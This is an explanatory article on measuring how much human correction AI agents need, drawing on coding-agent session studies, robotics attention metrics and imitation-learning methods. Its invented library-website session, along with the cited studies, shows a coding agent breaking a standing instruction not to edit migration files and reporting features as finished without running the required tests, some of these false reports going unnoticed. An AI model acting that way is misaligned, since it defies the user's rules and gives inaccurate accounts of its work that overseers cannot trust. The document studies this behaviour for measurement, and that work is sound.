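# Measuring how much human correction an AI agent needs over a session

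## What correction burden means, with a sample session

Correction burden is the time and effort a person spends correcting an AI agent while it works. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, searching the web or filling in forms. People now leave agents to work for minutes or hours at a stretch, but someone still has to notice when the work goes wrong, stop it, and repeat the rules the agent has broken. Roboticists were measuring this kind of attention long before language models existed. Most of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, because some programmers publish complete logs of their work with them.

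### What a session looks like

A person uses a coding agent through a chat window. The person types a request, such as "add a login page". The agent reads files, runs commands and changes code, often taking dozens of actions in a row, and ends with a short written account of what it did. The person reads the account, perhaps tries the page, and types the next message. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 such sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. In the sessions that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, half of the agent's stretches of work lasted about 20 seconds or less, but one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more.

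A *session* is one continuous stretch of work by a person and an agent on related tasks, from the first instruction to the last action. A *turn* is one user message and all the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) lists three ways a turn can end: the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts.

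A *standing instruction* is a rule that applies for the rest of the session, such as "never touch the payment code". An *opportunity* is a turn in which a standing instruction applies, so the agent can obey or violate it. A turn spent rewording the help page is not an opportunity for the payment rule. An agent that never has an opportunity to break the payment rule will have no violations of it, but that is very little evidence that it would obey the rule.

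### Why task success is not enough

Most tests of coding agents supply the whole task description at the start and check the code at the end. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, object that two agents can earn the same final score while requiring very different amounts of effort from the user. One may succeed from a rough request while the other needs a detailed specification, several reminders and a lot of correcting. Wang, Yang and colleagues, in *Position*, describe such a session as a "clarification spiral", in which the agent starts building on a wrong assumption, the user rejects the result and explains further, and a new misunderstanding turns up.

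Success rate is a reasonable stand-in for correction burden when comparing models' averages, since better agents tend to need less correcting. Wu and colleagues ran seven models on 109 tasks with a simulated user (a language model that plays the person) and found a correlation of −0.92 between the models' pass rates and their need for correction. Because that correlation is between averages for seven models, we can infer little from it about any one session. The averages also have exceptions. GPT-5.5 passed more often than GLM-5.1, 58% against 52%, but drew slightly more correction.

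A result may be good because the person kept stepping in. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to what the agent had done. In 90.5% of the episodes, the only harm was extra effort or lost trust for the developer, with no damage to the code or the system. Testing the finished code would not detect that harm.

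### The kinds of intervention

An *intervention* is any unplanned action by which the person changes what the agent is doing or has done. Three kinds arrive as ordinary messages after the agent has stopped, and Baumann and colleagues give examples of each. In a *correction*, such as "You changed the wrong file", the person tells the agent that it departed from what they asked or intended, and usually how. In a *rejection*, such as "Undo that", the person refuses the work, which may work as built, without explaining what was wrong with it. In a *failure report*, such as "It's still crashing", the person describes a symptom and leaves the diagnosis to the agent. Wu and colleagues add a softer form, the nudge, in which the person hints at doubt without asserting a fault, and they count it as a fifth of a correction.

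An *interruption* stops the agent in the middle of its work, and it is often also a correction. In one session from SWE-chat, the user asked for a change to a README file (a project's introductory notes), the agent began running installation commands, and the user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. But people also interrupt for other reasons, so counting every interruption as a correction would misclassify many of them. Anthropic used its own model to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, in 7% the user already had enough help to go on alone, and in 5% the user wanted to change the requirements.

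In a *takeover*, the person does the step by hand. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes users who step in when a web agent keeps repeating a useless action and get the task moving again by carrying out a few steps themselves. Tang and colleagues found that takeovers were most common where the agent had done more than the developer requested, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to undo. They could count only the takeovers that developers mentioned, because a programmer who just fixes a line in the editor leaves no message in the log.

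The agent starts the remaining two kinds of contact, so they are not interventions. A *permission prompt* is the agent's request for approval before it takes a particular action. By default, Claude Code sends one before it runs a command or modifies a file, and users accept 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A refusal can still include a correction, as when a user declines a prompt and adds "I told you not to touch that folder." An *answer to the agent's question* is the user's reply when the agent asks something. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request.

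These distinctions substantially change the count. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) reports 29 user interventions across six programs, each taking about five minutes. Ten clarified what the task required, three restarted a stalled system, and only six dealt with an agent that had gone off track.

### Corrections, changes of mind and refinements

We can tell these apart by comparing the agent's work with what the person had asked for or meant *when the agent did it*. If the work departed from that, the person's next message is a correction. If the work matched but the person now wants something else, the message is a change of mind. If the work was right so far and the person adds a detail, the message is ordinary refinement.

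*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) represents a user's intent as a task *f*, a set of details *C*, and the subset of *C* that the user has revealed so far. Suppose a user asks for a restaurant in New York. "I am vegan" is a refinement, because it adds to the revealed subset without changing *f* or *C*. "Make it Brooklyn" is a change of mind, because it changes a value in *C* that the agent already had. "Now book a table" replaces *f*. None of these messages implies that the agent did anything wrong.

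Published labels do not always separate agent faults from users' changes of mind. Baumann and colleagues label "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, along with real complaints, so treating their count of corrections as a count of agent faults would overstate the faults. They do treat "change the button color to blue" as normal progress. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses a different rule, designed for replaying old sessions with new agents. It records two separate requests when new information leads the user to replace a request, but keeps one request and updates its criteria when the user only clarifies what they want from the same outcome.

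A message that changes the plan should not count against the agent, but a message that has to repeat the change should. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, a user might suggest Brooklyn, then say to stay with New York, and the agent searches Brooklyn anyway. If the user then writes "New York, please", it looks like another change of mind, but it is a correction because the user had settled on New York before the search began. This kind of error is plausible. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that merely mentioning a change and then rejecting it can lead a model away from the task. In *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the mean task score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as conversations contained more superseded and withdrawn information.

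Refinements can be hard to tell from corrections. Participants in the study of web agents asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and only realised that the brand mattered when they watched the agent choose. One can argue that a good assistant would have asked first. But the participants had stated no preference, and perhaps had not formed one, so it seems fairer to call their message about the brand a refinement. If the agent had ignored a stated limit of $100 on a pair of shoes, a message pointing that out would be a correction.

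### Burden that the agent causes, and oversight worth having

As a rough test, time counts as correction burden if a sensible person wouldn't have spent it on an agent that turned out to make no mistakes. Writing the opening instruction doesn't count, because every agent needs one, but having to repeat it half an hour later does. Approving a command that deletes customer records doesn't count, because the person can't know in advance that the command is right and so would sensibly check it anyway.

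Permission prompts fall on both sides of this distinction. When users accept 93% of them, much of the clicking changes nothing, though a few well-placed refusals could justify all of it. Anthropic argues that oversight requires only that the person can step in when it matters, not that they approve every action. Answering an agent's question also takes the user a moment, but it may prevent a correction. In SWE-chat, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back in about half of their prompts. An agent designed only to minimise human time would ask even less often.

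Not every correction is wholly the agent's fault. Tang and colleagues traced 15% of their episodes to an instruction that left too much open, and 36% to the agent failing to follow a clear one. The corrections were also useful. In 91% of the cases where the log showed that a problem was resolved, the agent fixed it only after the developer objected. It therefore makes sense to reduce the need for corrections without discouraging people from making them, and to count time spent on corrections separately from time spent on approvals and instructions.

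### A sample session

The session below is invented, to give the measures something definite to work on. It has 20 turns over 120 minutes. A librarian is using a coding agent to let readers reserve books on the library's website, and gives two standing instructions at turn 1:

- **Instruction A:** do not edit the migration files. These are scripts that change the structure of the site's database, and a colleague looks after them.
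- **Instruction B:** run the tests before reporting success.

Both are realistic. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common fault was violating an explicit constraint (38% of episodes). Misreporting the state of the work, often by declaring success too early, accounted for 23%.

Instruction A applies when the work requires a change to the database, and instruction B applies when the agent reports a new feature as finished. If the agent is only repairing a breach that the person has just pointed out, the turn does not count as a new opportunity for the same instruction. A dash marks a turn where the instruction does not apply.

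| Turn | The person's message | The agent's work | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Describes the feature; gives A and B | Reads the code, proposes a plan | – | – |
| 2 | Approves the plan | Starts by editing a migration file | violated | – |
| 3 | **Corrects A** | Restores the file | – | – |
| 4 | Asks for a "reserve" button | Adds it, reports success without testing | – | violated |
| 5 | **Corrects B** | Runs the tests, then edits a migration file to cure a failure | violated | – |
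| 6 | **Corrects A** | Restores the file | – | – |
| 7 | Asks how the site treats overdue books | Explains | – | – |
| 8 | Asks for an e-mail to the next reader in line | Adds it, reports success without testing | – | violated |
| 9 | **Corrects B**; asks for a record of e-mails sent | Runs the tests; leaves the database change to the colleague | obeyed | – |
| 10 | Asks for a shorter e-mail (refinement) | Drafts two versions | – | – |
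| 11 | Picks one; asks for a page of reservations | Builds it, runs the tests, reports success | – | obeyed |
| 12 | Asks for a limit per reader | Edits a migration file to store the limit | violated | – |
| 13 | **Corrects A** | Restores the file | – | – |
| 14 | Wants a weekly list for staff instead of e-mails (change of mind) | Proposes a plan | – | – |
| 15 | Approves the plan | Builds the list, reports success without testing | – | violated, unnoticed |
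| 16 | Asks to keep cancelled reservations on record | Leaves the database change to the colleague | obeyed | – |
| 17 | Asks which pages have changed | Lists them | – | – |
| 18 | Asks how readers could cancel | Proposes a button | – | – |
| 19 | Approves the button | Adds it, reports success without testing | – | violated, unnoticed |
| 20 | Asks to get the database ready for launch | Lists the changes for the colleague | obeyed | – |

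The librarian spends 6 minutes on the opening instruction, 20 minutes on the five corrections, and 4 minutes on 40 permission prompts from the agent. The example leaves out the time spent on the other messages.

The plain count is 5 corrections in 20 turns, against 7 violations. The librarian corrected all three violations of A but only the first two of the four violations of B, so searching the log for corrections alone would miss the last two.

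## How robotics measures the attention a robot needs

Roboticists wanted one person to run several robots at once, so they had to work out how much of a person's attention each robot takes. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, set out the framework that the studies below build on. They wanted robots that let a person do more with the same amount of attention, and had little interest in robots that never need anyone.

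### From the neglect curve to fan-out

One example is a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, and then stops. Its current effectiveness is the speed at which it approaches its target. The *neglect curve* plots that speed, averaged over many trips, against the time since the user last paid attention to the robot. The curve falls over time, and it falls sooner where obstacles are denser, so it describes a robot on a particular kind of task.

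The next step is to choose a threshold, the lowest effectiveness the user will accept. *Neglect time* (NT) is how long the robot stays above that threshold without human attention. *Interaction effort* (IE) is the time or mental effort the person spends each time they direct the robot. Working the controls is usually a small part of this. The person also has to choose which robot to help, understand its situation, plan what it should do, and translate the plan into commands.

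*Robot attention demand* (RAD) is the fraction of the person's time that one robot takes up:

RAD = IE / (IE + NT)

*Free time* is what remains, 1 − RAD. *Fan-out* is the number of such robots that one person could keep going:

fan-out = 1 / RAD = NT / IE + 1

Suppose a robot needs one minute of help and then runs for three minutes. In those three minutes, the person can help three others like it, so one person can run four robots. A car has almost no neglect time, so its RAD is close to 1 and one person can't drive two at once.

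### Applying this to the sample session

The librarian spent 30 of the 120 minutes on the opening instruction, the corrections and the permission prompts. That gives a RAD of 0.25, free time of 0.75 and a fan-out of 4. Taken literally, this fan-out means the librarian could run four such agents at once.

A fan-out of four is almost certainly too high. The log records when each message was sent, but not what the librarian did between messages. They may have watched the agent's commands, tried out the "reserve" button, or taken a break. If they spent 30 of the other 90 minutes watching, RAD doubles to 0.5 and the fan-out drops to 2. The 30 minutes originally counted also leave out ordinary requests.

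RAD is broader than correction burden because it also includes the opening instruction and the approvals. Corrections alone took 20 minutes, or 0.17 of the session. RAD also doesn't show how broken up the time is. If we count the instruction, corrections and prompts separately, the librarian dealt with the agent 46 times, for about 40 seconds on average, with about two minutes in between. It is hard to do much else in two-minute gaps, even if they add up to an hour and a half.

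### Measuring fan-out and free time

An observer can't tell whether someone staring at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming, so Olsen and Goodrich suggest inferring interaction effort from things that are easier to observe.

One way to measure fan-out is to give people one robot, then two, then three, and find the point where another robot no longer improves the result. This is realistic but slow, since every team size needs many trials. A quicker way is to give each person more robots than they can handle, count at regular intervals how many are working effectively, and take the average. Both methods underestimate fan-out if there is too little work for all the robots a person could direct. For example, if there are only two targets to reach, a third robot doesn't help, even if it is easy to direct.

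To measure free time, the experimenter gives the person a *secondary task*, such as mental arithmetic or reading e-mail, to do while working with the robot. If people do more arithmetic with interface B than with interface A, and the robot's work is no worse, B takes less attention. An arithmetic score isn't a fraction of time, so the method is better for comparing two designs than for calculating RAD exactly. But it would detect silent watching, which a log doesn't record. In the sample session, the librarian could have checked catalogue entries as a secondary task while the agent worked.

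### How a worse robot can get a better score

Olsen and Goodrich point out several ways these numbers can mislead. A slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so it has a longer neglect time. Likewise, if the librarian's agent had taken twice as long to do the same work, with the same 30 minutes of attention, neglect time would have risen from 90 minutes to 180 and fan-out from 4 to 7, but the librarian would only have waited longer. It therefore makes little sense to report neglect time without also reporting how much work got done.

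Neglect time also depends on the user. Someone who distrusts a robot steps in sooner, which shortens the robot's measured neglect time even if it was doing fine.

More autonomy can make a robot harder to instruct. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that reasons for itself for long periods but accepts instructions only in formal logic. Writing those instructions could take so long that robot attention demand (RAD) goes up. A coding agent that works alone for an hour, but only if given a ten-page specification, may have the same problem.

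### What tests with operators found

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) tested the framework with simulated robots searching a maze. They first tried to measure neglect time in advance by giving a robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in actual use. People redirected the robot early when they saw dead ends coming, and they set it short, easy goals because they didn't trust it with harder ones.

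Olsen and Wood switched to *activity time*, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. They divided this by interaction time to get fan-out. For an agent that sits idle while the person types, this gives a fan-out one lower than the original formula does. The sample session has a fan-out of 90/30 = 3, because if the librarian ran four agents, one would always be waiting for instructions.

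In the main experiments, groups of eight people raced each other for prize money, because earlier volunteers, paid just for turning up, had often not tried very hard. Each person had 18 robots and 10 targets to find. There were three types of robot with identical controls, so the calculated interaction effort should have been about the same for all three if the fan-out equation was right.

| Robot's response to an obstacle | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, large screen | Interaction effort, small screen |
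|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 4.48 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.47 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 3.63 |

Both effort columns are for mazes with 35% obstacles. On the large screen, the three values did not differ significantly, as predicted. The small screen forced people to scroll and raised all three values, so the measure does respond to a worse interface. But the small screen raised the simplest robot's value more than the others', which the equation doesn't explain. That robot's fan-out had fallen to 1.12, and people were steering a single robot almost continuously.

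In another round, Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robot five times faster, and its fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62, which confirmed the warning about speed. The calculated effort fell too, from 3.51 to 2.53, probably because people had fewer active robots to keep track of.

Average activity time divided by the average number of active robots is the average time between commands, which measures effort fairly only if people are busy the whole time. Someone who gave few commands because they had stopped working would appear to put a lot of effort into each one. The prize money mattered because it gave people a reason to stay busy.

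In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) had forty students drive simulated robots through mazes. To stop students from stepping in early, the software locked each robot for 5 to 60 seconds after a student had finished with it, and gave the student a second robot to drive or sums to do. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot following a series of points on a map was still working at about 40% of its capacity. Robots that students steered with a joystick, or directed one junction at a time, were at or near zero.

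The ranking was less clear when eight people drove a real robot in a condemned building while playing Tetris as the secondary task. The robot given a series of points again tolerated neglect better. But its estimate of its position wasn't always exact, and the robot directed one junction at a time reached higher peak performance. Which is better depends on whether the operator can spare the attention.

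Crandall and colleagues also tested whether measurements on single robots could predict how a team would do. They used measurements from 13 people to predict how long teams of three robots would take to collect nine targets. A separate group of 24 people then ran the teams. The predictions were close in simple mazes and ranked the types of team almost correctly throughout. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much faster than predicted because they parked robots in different areas and waited for a target to appear near one of them. This strategy violated the model's assumption that each robot had its own separate job.

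The same study treats RAD as an estimate of workload only to the extent that time predicts workload. Ten minutes of puzzling over a subtle fault and ten minutes of clicking "approve" count equally toward RAD, although a workload questionnaire might show a difference between them.

### Time that robots spend waiting

The original formula assumes that the person turns up as soon as a robot needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the delays. A robot may wait while the person works out what to do, which they count as part of interaction time (IT). It may wait in a queue because the person is busy with another robot. Or it may wait because the person hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. With WT standing for the queueing and unnoticed time, the formula becomes:

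fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of the drones' waiting time in the quieter session and 72% in the busier one. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the computer gave.

The 36% drop came with the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Operators still failed to notice problems. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes, but its users became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The measured time that problems went unnoticed may also be too low, because Cummings and Mitchell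 counted it only when the operator was doing nothing else.

The sample session contains waiting of this kind. At turn 15, the agent reported success without running the tests, and the librarian didn't notice. If the agent spent 18 of the 90 minutes we counted as neglect time building on that untested work, neglect time is 72 minutes, waiting time is 18, and fan-out falls from 4 to 72/(30 + 18) + 1 = 2.5. Those 18 minutes are hard to find because a session log doesn't record when the agent is in trouble. Cummings and Mitchell could measure waiting time because their simulator recorded when a drone was in trouble.

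In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) checked both formulas against teams of two, four, six and eight robots. Twelve people had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get every robot out. They did best with somewhere between four and six robots. Larger teams collected at least as many objects but left more robots behind.

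Neither formula reliably predicted the right fan-out. The original formula predicted a fan-out below 2.5 from the two-robot sessions and 4.3 from the eight-robot sessions. Adding the waiting time made the predictions steadier but much too low, at about 1.6 to 1.8 when calculated from the study's averages.

The original formula drifted because measured neglect time rose from 22 seconds with two robots to 52 seconds with eight, though the robots were identical. Crandall and Cummings had counted neglect time until the person came back or the robot reached its goal. People with more robots came back later, so overloading the supervisor made the robots look more autonomous. I expect the same in logs of software agents, because a user who is too busy to look will interrupt less, and the agent's neglect time will seem to improve.

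### Intervention rates and response times

Fan-out matters most to someone running several machines. *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) lists some simpler measures for a person running only one. It uses "intervention" only for unplanned interactions, and suggests recording how many occur per unit of time, how long each one takes and whether it works. The librarian made five corrections in two hours, or 2.5 an hour, and each took four minutes.

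They also suggest comparing operator time with robot time. If an operator spends 5 minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. The librarian's ratio is 30 minutes to 90, or 1:3. They further suggest counting the interruptions that the operator rates as non-critical, a measure that would suit permission prompts well.

Researchers don't all use the same terms. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues use "correction" for repairing what a robot has done and "intervention" for changing what it will do next. "Restore that file, and leave the migrations alone from now on" would be both a correction and an intervention. Anyone comparing published rates should check which of the two the researchers counted.

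*Intervention response time* is the delay between a problem and the operator's action. Steinfeld and colleagues split it into four parts:

- the time for the robot's request to reach the operator
- the time for the operator to notice it
- the time to understand the situation and plan
- the time to carry out the plan

The split is useful because each delay has a different remedy. If an agent waits half an hour at a permission prompt because the user is at lunch, a louder alert might help. If the user sees the prompt immediately but needs ten minutes to work out what the agent is trying to do, the agent should explain itself better.

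Steinfeld and colleagues measure response time from when the robot asks for help or the operator recognises the problem. Neither happened at turn 15 of the sample session, so the violation there has no response time. An average response time therefore leaves out the faults that went unnoticed longest.

### Disengagement reports for self-driving cars

California has published annual reports in which companies testing self-driving cars on its roads had to list their *disengagements*, meaning every time a car left autonomous mode. Dividing the miles driven by the disengagements gives a single measure of intervention for each company, which could be used to rank them.

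The count included many takeovers that had nothing to do with safety. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* for new rules, the California DMV (Department of Motor Vehicles) complained of over-reporting because companies had to include routine and precautionary takeovers. The DMV also notes that companies did not have to file reports for cars operating under deployment permits, so the figures left out cars that had moved beyond testing.

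Such a ranking can also mislead because a company that drives on quiet, familiar roads should need fewer takeovers than one that drives in a crowded city centre. And a company could improve its figure by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which a regulator should not want to encourage.

The DMV dropped the requirement in the rules it announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. Depending on the permit, companies must also report collisions, immobilised vehicles, miles travelled and traffic violations, according to Inside Global Tech. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when they see a self-driving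 car apparently break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

The new definition should remove a lot of noise, but it requires more judgement. Under the old rule, a company only had to record that the car had left autonomous mode. Now someone has to decide why the driver took over, and a driver who acted early may never find out whether the car would have coped. I think the collision reports and police notices are the more important change, because they can reveal failures that the person supervising the car missed. For a coding agent, test results, code reviews and bug reports could reveal failures that the user missed.

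### What carries over to software agents

RAD carries over easily to AI agents, provided that the person's time includes reading and watching. Secondary tasks, the four parts of response time and the correction for waiting also carry over easily. Fan-out matters to anyone running several agents at once, but it assumes that the agents work independently. Four agents editing the same website can break each other's work, so a fan-out calculated from one agent is probably too high.

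Neglect time is harder to transfer to software agents. It is obvious when a robot has stopped at a tree, but a coding agent that skipped the tests may write the same positive report as one that ran them. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem in robots, in which one heading quickly into a dead end seemed to be doing well. That robot eventually gets stuck, whereas a software agent can finish the job with the fault still in it.

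We also cannot use the length of an agent's turns as its neglect time. An agent may stop after a few seconds because it has finished a small request, not because it needs help. A faster model would have shorter turns without needing more help. A better measure would be how long the agent's work stays acceptable, which means checking the work.

The framework also doesn't account for what an agent should remember. When a robot meets a new rock, it needs a new direction, and nobody minds that the last direction didn't help. The librarian gave instruction A at turn 1 and had corrected the agent twice before it edited a migration file again at turn 12. RAD counts the minutes spent on that third correction the same as minutes spent on a new problem. The hope is that robots that learn from interventions will need less intervention over time, but an average over the whole session can't show whether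 they do.

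## How interactive learning counts human supervision

In *interactive imitation learning*, a person takes over from a robot or corrects it when it goes wrong. The correction becomes training data for the robot's *policy*, the program that chooses actions based on what the sensors detect. If the training works, the person should have less to correct over time. Researchers in this field differ on what they count as help.

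### DAgger: labelling every situation

The simplest way to train a robot by imitation is to record a person doing the task and train the policy to copy them. But a skilled person rarely gets into trouble, so the recordings contain few examples of recovery. A robot that makes one small mistake ends up in a situation it has never seen and makes a worse mistake. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step.

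Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Train a first policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy act, and record every situation it gets into.
3. Have the expert label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add the labels to the data, retrain on all of it, and return to step 2.

If the expert could recover from any mistake within a few steps, the number of mistakes now grows only in proportion to T.

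In interactive learning, the human's burden is the number of situations the expert has to label. DAgger requires a label for every situation the robot encounters, so the burden doesn't fall as the policy improves. A robot that makes 15 decisions a second would need 9,000 labels for ten minutes of driving, even if it drove perfectly.

### HG-DAgger: the person decides when to take over

People also find it hard to label actions without being in control. In some versions of DAgger, the expert's steering has no effect because the policy is driving. In others, control switches randomly between the expert and the policy, which feels like a delay in the steering. *HG-DAgger* (human-gated DAgger; Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to take control. The person watches, takes over when the robot gets into an unsafe situation, steers it back to safety, and returns control.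 Only the person's actions during takeovers become training data.

In the test, a car wove between parked cars on a two-lane road. Each method started with 10,000 labels from an expert driver and then added 2,000 in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. HG-DAgger fell short of 2,000 labels in its last round because the car was by then avoiding unsafe situations without help.

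By this count, a driver who watches for an hour without touching the wheel has done no work. The method relies on the driver noticing danger in time. Kelly and colleagues warn against using it where an expert can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react, which seems to apply to a coding agent that skips its tests.

### LazyDAgger: each switch of control has a cost

A person who helps a robot has to drop what they are doing, take control, and work out what is going on. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, include this in their formula for the burden on the supervisor:

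B = L · C + D

*C* is the expected number of switches of control in one attempt at the task, counting both directions. *D* is the expected number of actions the person takes. *L* is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Ten takeovers of two actions each add up to 20*L* + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each add up to only 4*L* + 20.

In both LazyDAgger and the earlier SafeDAgger, the robot asks for help when it predicts that its next action would differ from the person's by more than a set threshold. In SafeDAgger, the robot takes control back as soon as the predicted difference falls below that threshold, so control can switch back and forth. In LazyDAgger, the robot waits until the difference between its proposed action and what the person actually does falls below a stricter threshold, so the person takes over less often but for longer.

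In one experiment, a robot arm had to smooth, align and fold a crumpled cloth. Over ten attempts, SafeDAgger needed 53 switches and 34 human actions, and LazyDAgger needed 21 switches and 43 human actions. Which was less work depends on the cost of a switch:

| Cost of one switch (L) | SafeDAgger: 53L + 34 | LazyDAgger: 21L + 43 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 43 |
| 0.28 | 49 | 49 |
| 1 | 87 | 64 |
| 5 | 299 | 148 |

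If switching took no time, SafeDAgger would require less human work than LazyDAgger. LazyDAgger requires less once a switch takes more than about 0.28 times as long as one action. In three simulated walking and running tasks, this threshold ranged from 0 to 7.6 times the length of an action, so it makes little sense to rank two methods without estimating L, the time a switch takes.

The table leaves out how often the robot succeeded. LazyDAgger folded the cloth in eight of its ten attempts and SafeDAgger in two. SafeDAgger took 17 human actions per folded cloth and LazyDAgger about 5, so LazyDAgger needed less human work even if switching control between the robot and the human counts as no work.

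Suppose each correction and each permission prompt in the librarian's session requires two switches, one away from other work and one back. By the same formula, the five corrections take 10L + 20 minutes and the 40 prompts take 80L + 4 minutes. If switching took no time, the corrections would take five times as long as the prompts. But the prompts take longer in total once each switch exceeds about 14 seconds. The actual time would be lower for prompts that arrive in bunches, or if the librarian is watching the agent anyway.

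### ThriftyDAgger: fewer takeovers, but longer ones

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) adds a second reason for a robot to ask for help. The robot asks when a situation is *novel*, meaning unlike its training data, or *risky*, meaning the robot will probably fail even if the situation is familiar. For example, a robot threading a ring onto a peg may have often seen the ring wedged against the side but not learned how to free it. The user chooses how often the robot should ask, such as in 1% of steps, and the software sets the thresholds for novelty and risk to match.

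The burden formula looks slightly different:

B = C · (L + I)

Here *C* counts only switches from robot to person, *L* covers the switch in both directions, and *I* is the number of human actions per takeover. The idea is the same as in the LazyDAgger formula, but *L* is twice as large, so anyone comparing the two should convert *L* first.

The table shows results for the ring-and-peg task in simulation. The first three numeric columns are averages per successful attempt during training, and the last is the trained robot's success rate without help.

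| Method | Takeovers | Human actions | Robot actions | Success alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 88.8 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 102.1 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 97.1 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 60.0 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger had the fewest takeovers but the most human actions. By the formula, it takes less human work than HG-DAgger only if switching to the robot and back takes longer than about 38 actions. But HG-DAgger also requires the person to watch the robot's 97 actions to know when to step in. If watching counts the same as acting, HG-DAgger takes 117 steps of the person's time and ThriftyDAgger takes 44.

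*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) counts watching as supervision by adding up every step that the expert has to monitor. This may overstate the burden, because it treats a minute of watching as equal to a minute of steering. *Easy-IIL* (2026) measures the two separately, as passive and active burden. It reports a nine- to tenfold reduction in active burden, mostly from having another program stand in for the person.

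A user study gives some idea of how much attention supervision takes. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots, and played a card-matching memory game whenever no robot needed them. With HG-DAgger, they had to watch all three robots continuously, so they couldn't play. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots finished 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 with HG-DAgger, and the people took slightly fewer actions. People using ThriftyDAgger also found 33 pairs of cards, compared with 21 with LazyDAgger and 18 with SafeDAgger.

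Robots that ask for help may not ask when they should. In the cloth-folding experiment, both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't request help even though its action was far from what a person would have done. These missed requests didn't add to the burden.

### Fleet-DAgger: return on human effort

With many robots and few people, the question becomes how much work gets done for each unit of human time. Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, call this *return on human effort* (ROHE):

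ROHE = E[ (M / N) · Σₜ r̄(sᵗ, aᵗ) / (1 + Σₜ ‖ωᵗ‖²) ]

*N* is the number of robots and *M* is the number of people. The top sum adds the reward that all the robots earn, which in the experiments is one point per completed task. ωᵗ is a table of who is helping which robot at time *t*, with a 1 for each such pair, and ‖ωᵗ‖² is the number of ones. The bottom sum is therefore the total human time spent helping, and the extra 1 avoids dividing by zero. *E* means the average over many runs.

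Suppose ten people look after 100 robots. With one method, the robots complete 500 tasks and the people spend 999 time steps helping, so the return is 0.1 × 500/1000 = 0.05. With another, the robots complete 400 tasks with 499 steps of help, for a return of 0.08. The second method completes more tasks per step of help, but a warehouse operator who needs 500 parcels packed might still prefer the first.

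In simulations with 100 robots and ten supervisors, all of them trained programs, the best rule for assigning supervisors to robots achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. In a physical test with four robot arms and two human helpers, the best rule was only slightly ahead. The formula assumes that people move between robots instantly and always understand the situation, so it leaves out the burden of switching that LazyDAgger measures.

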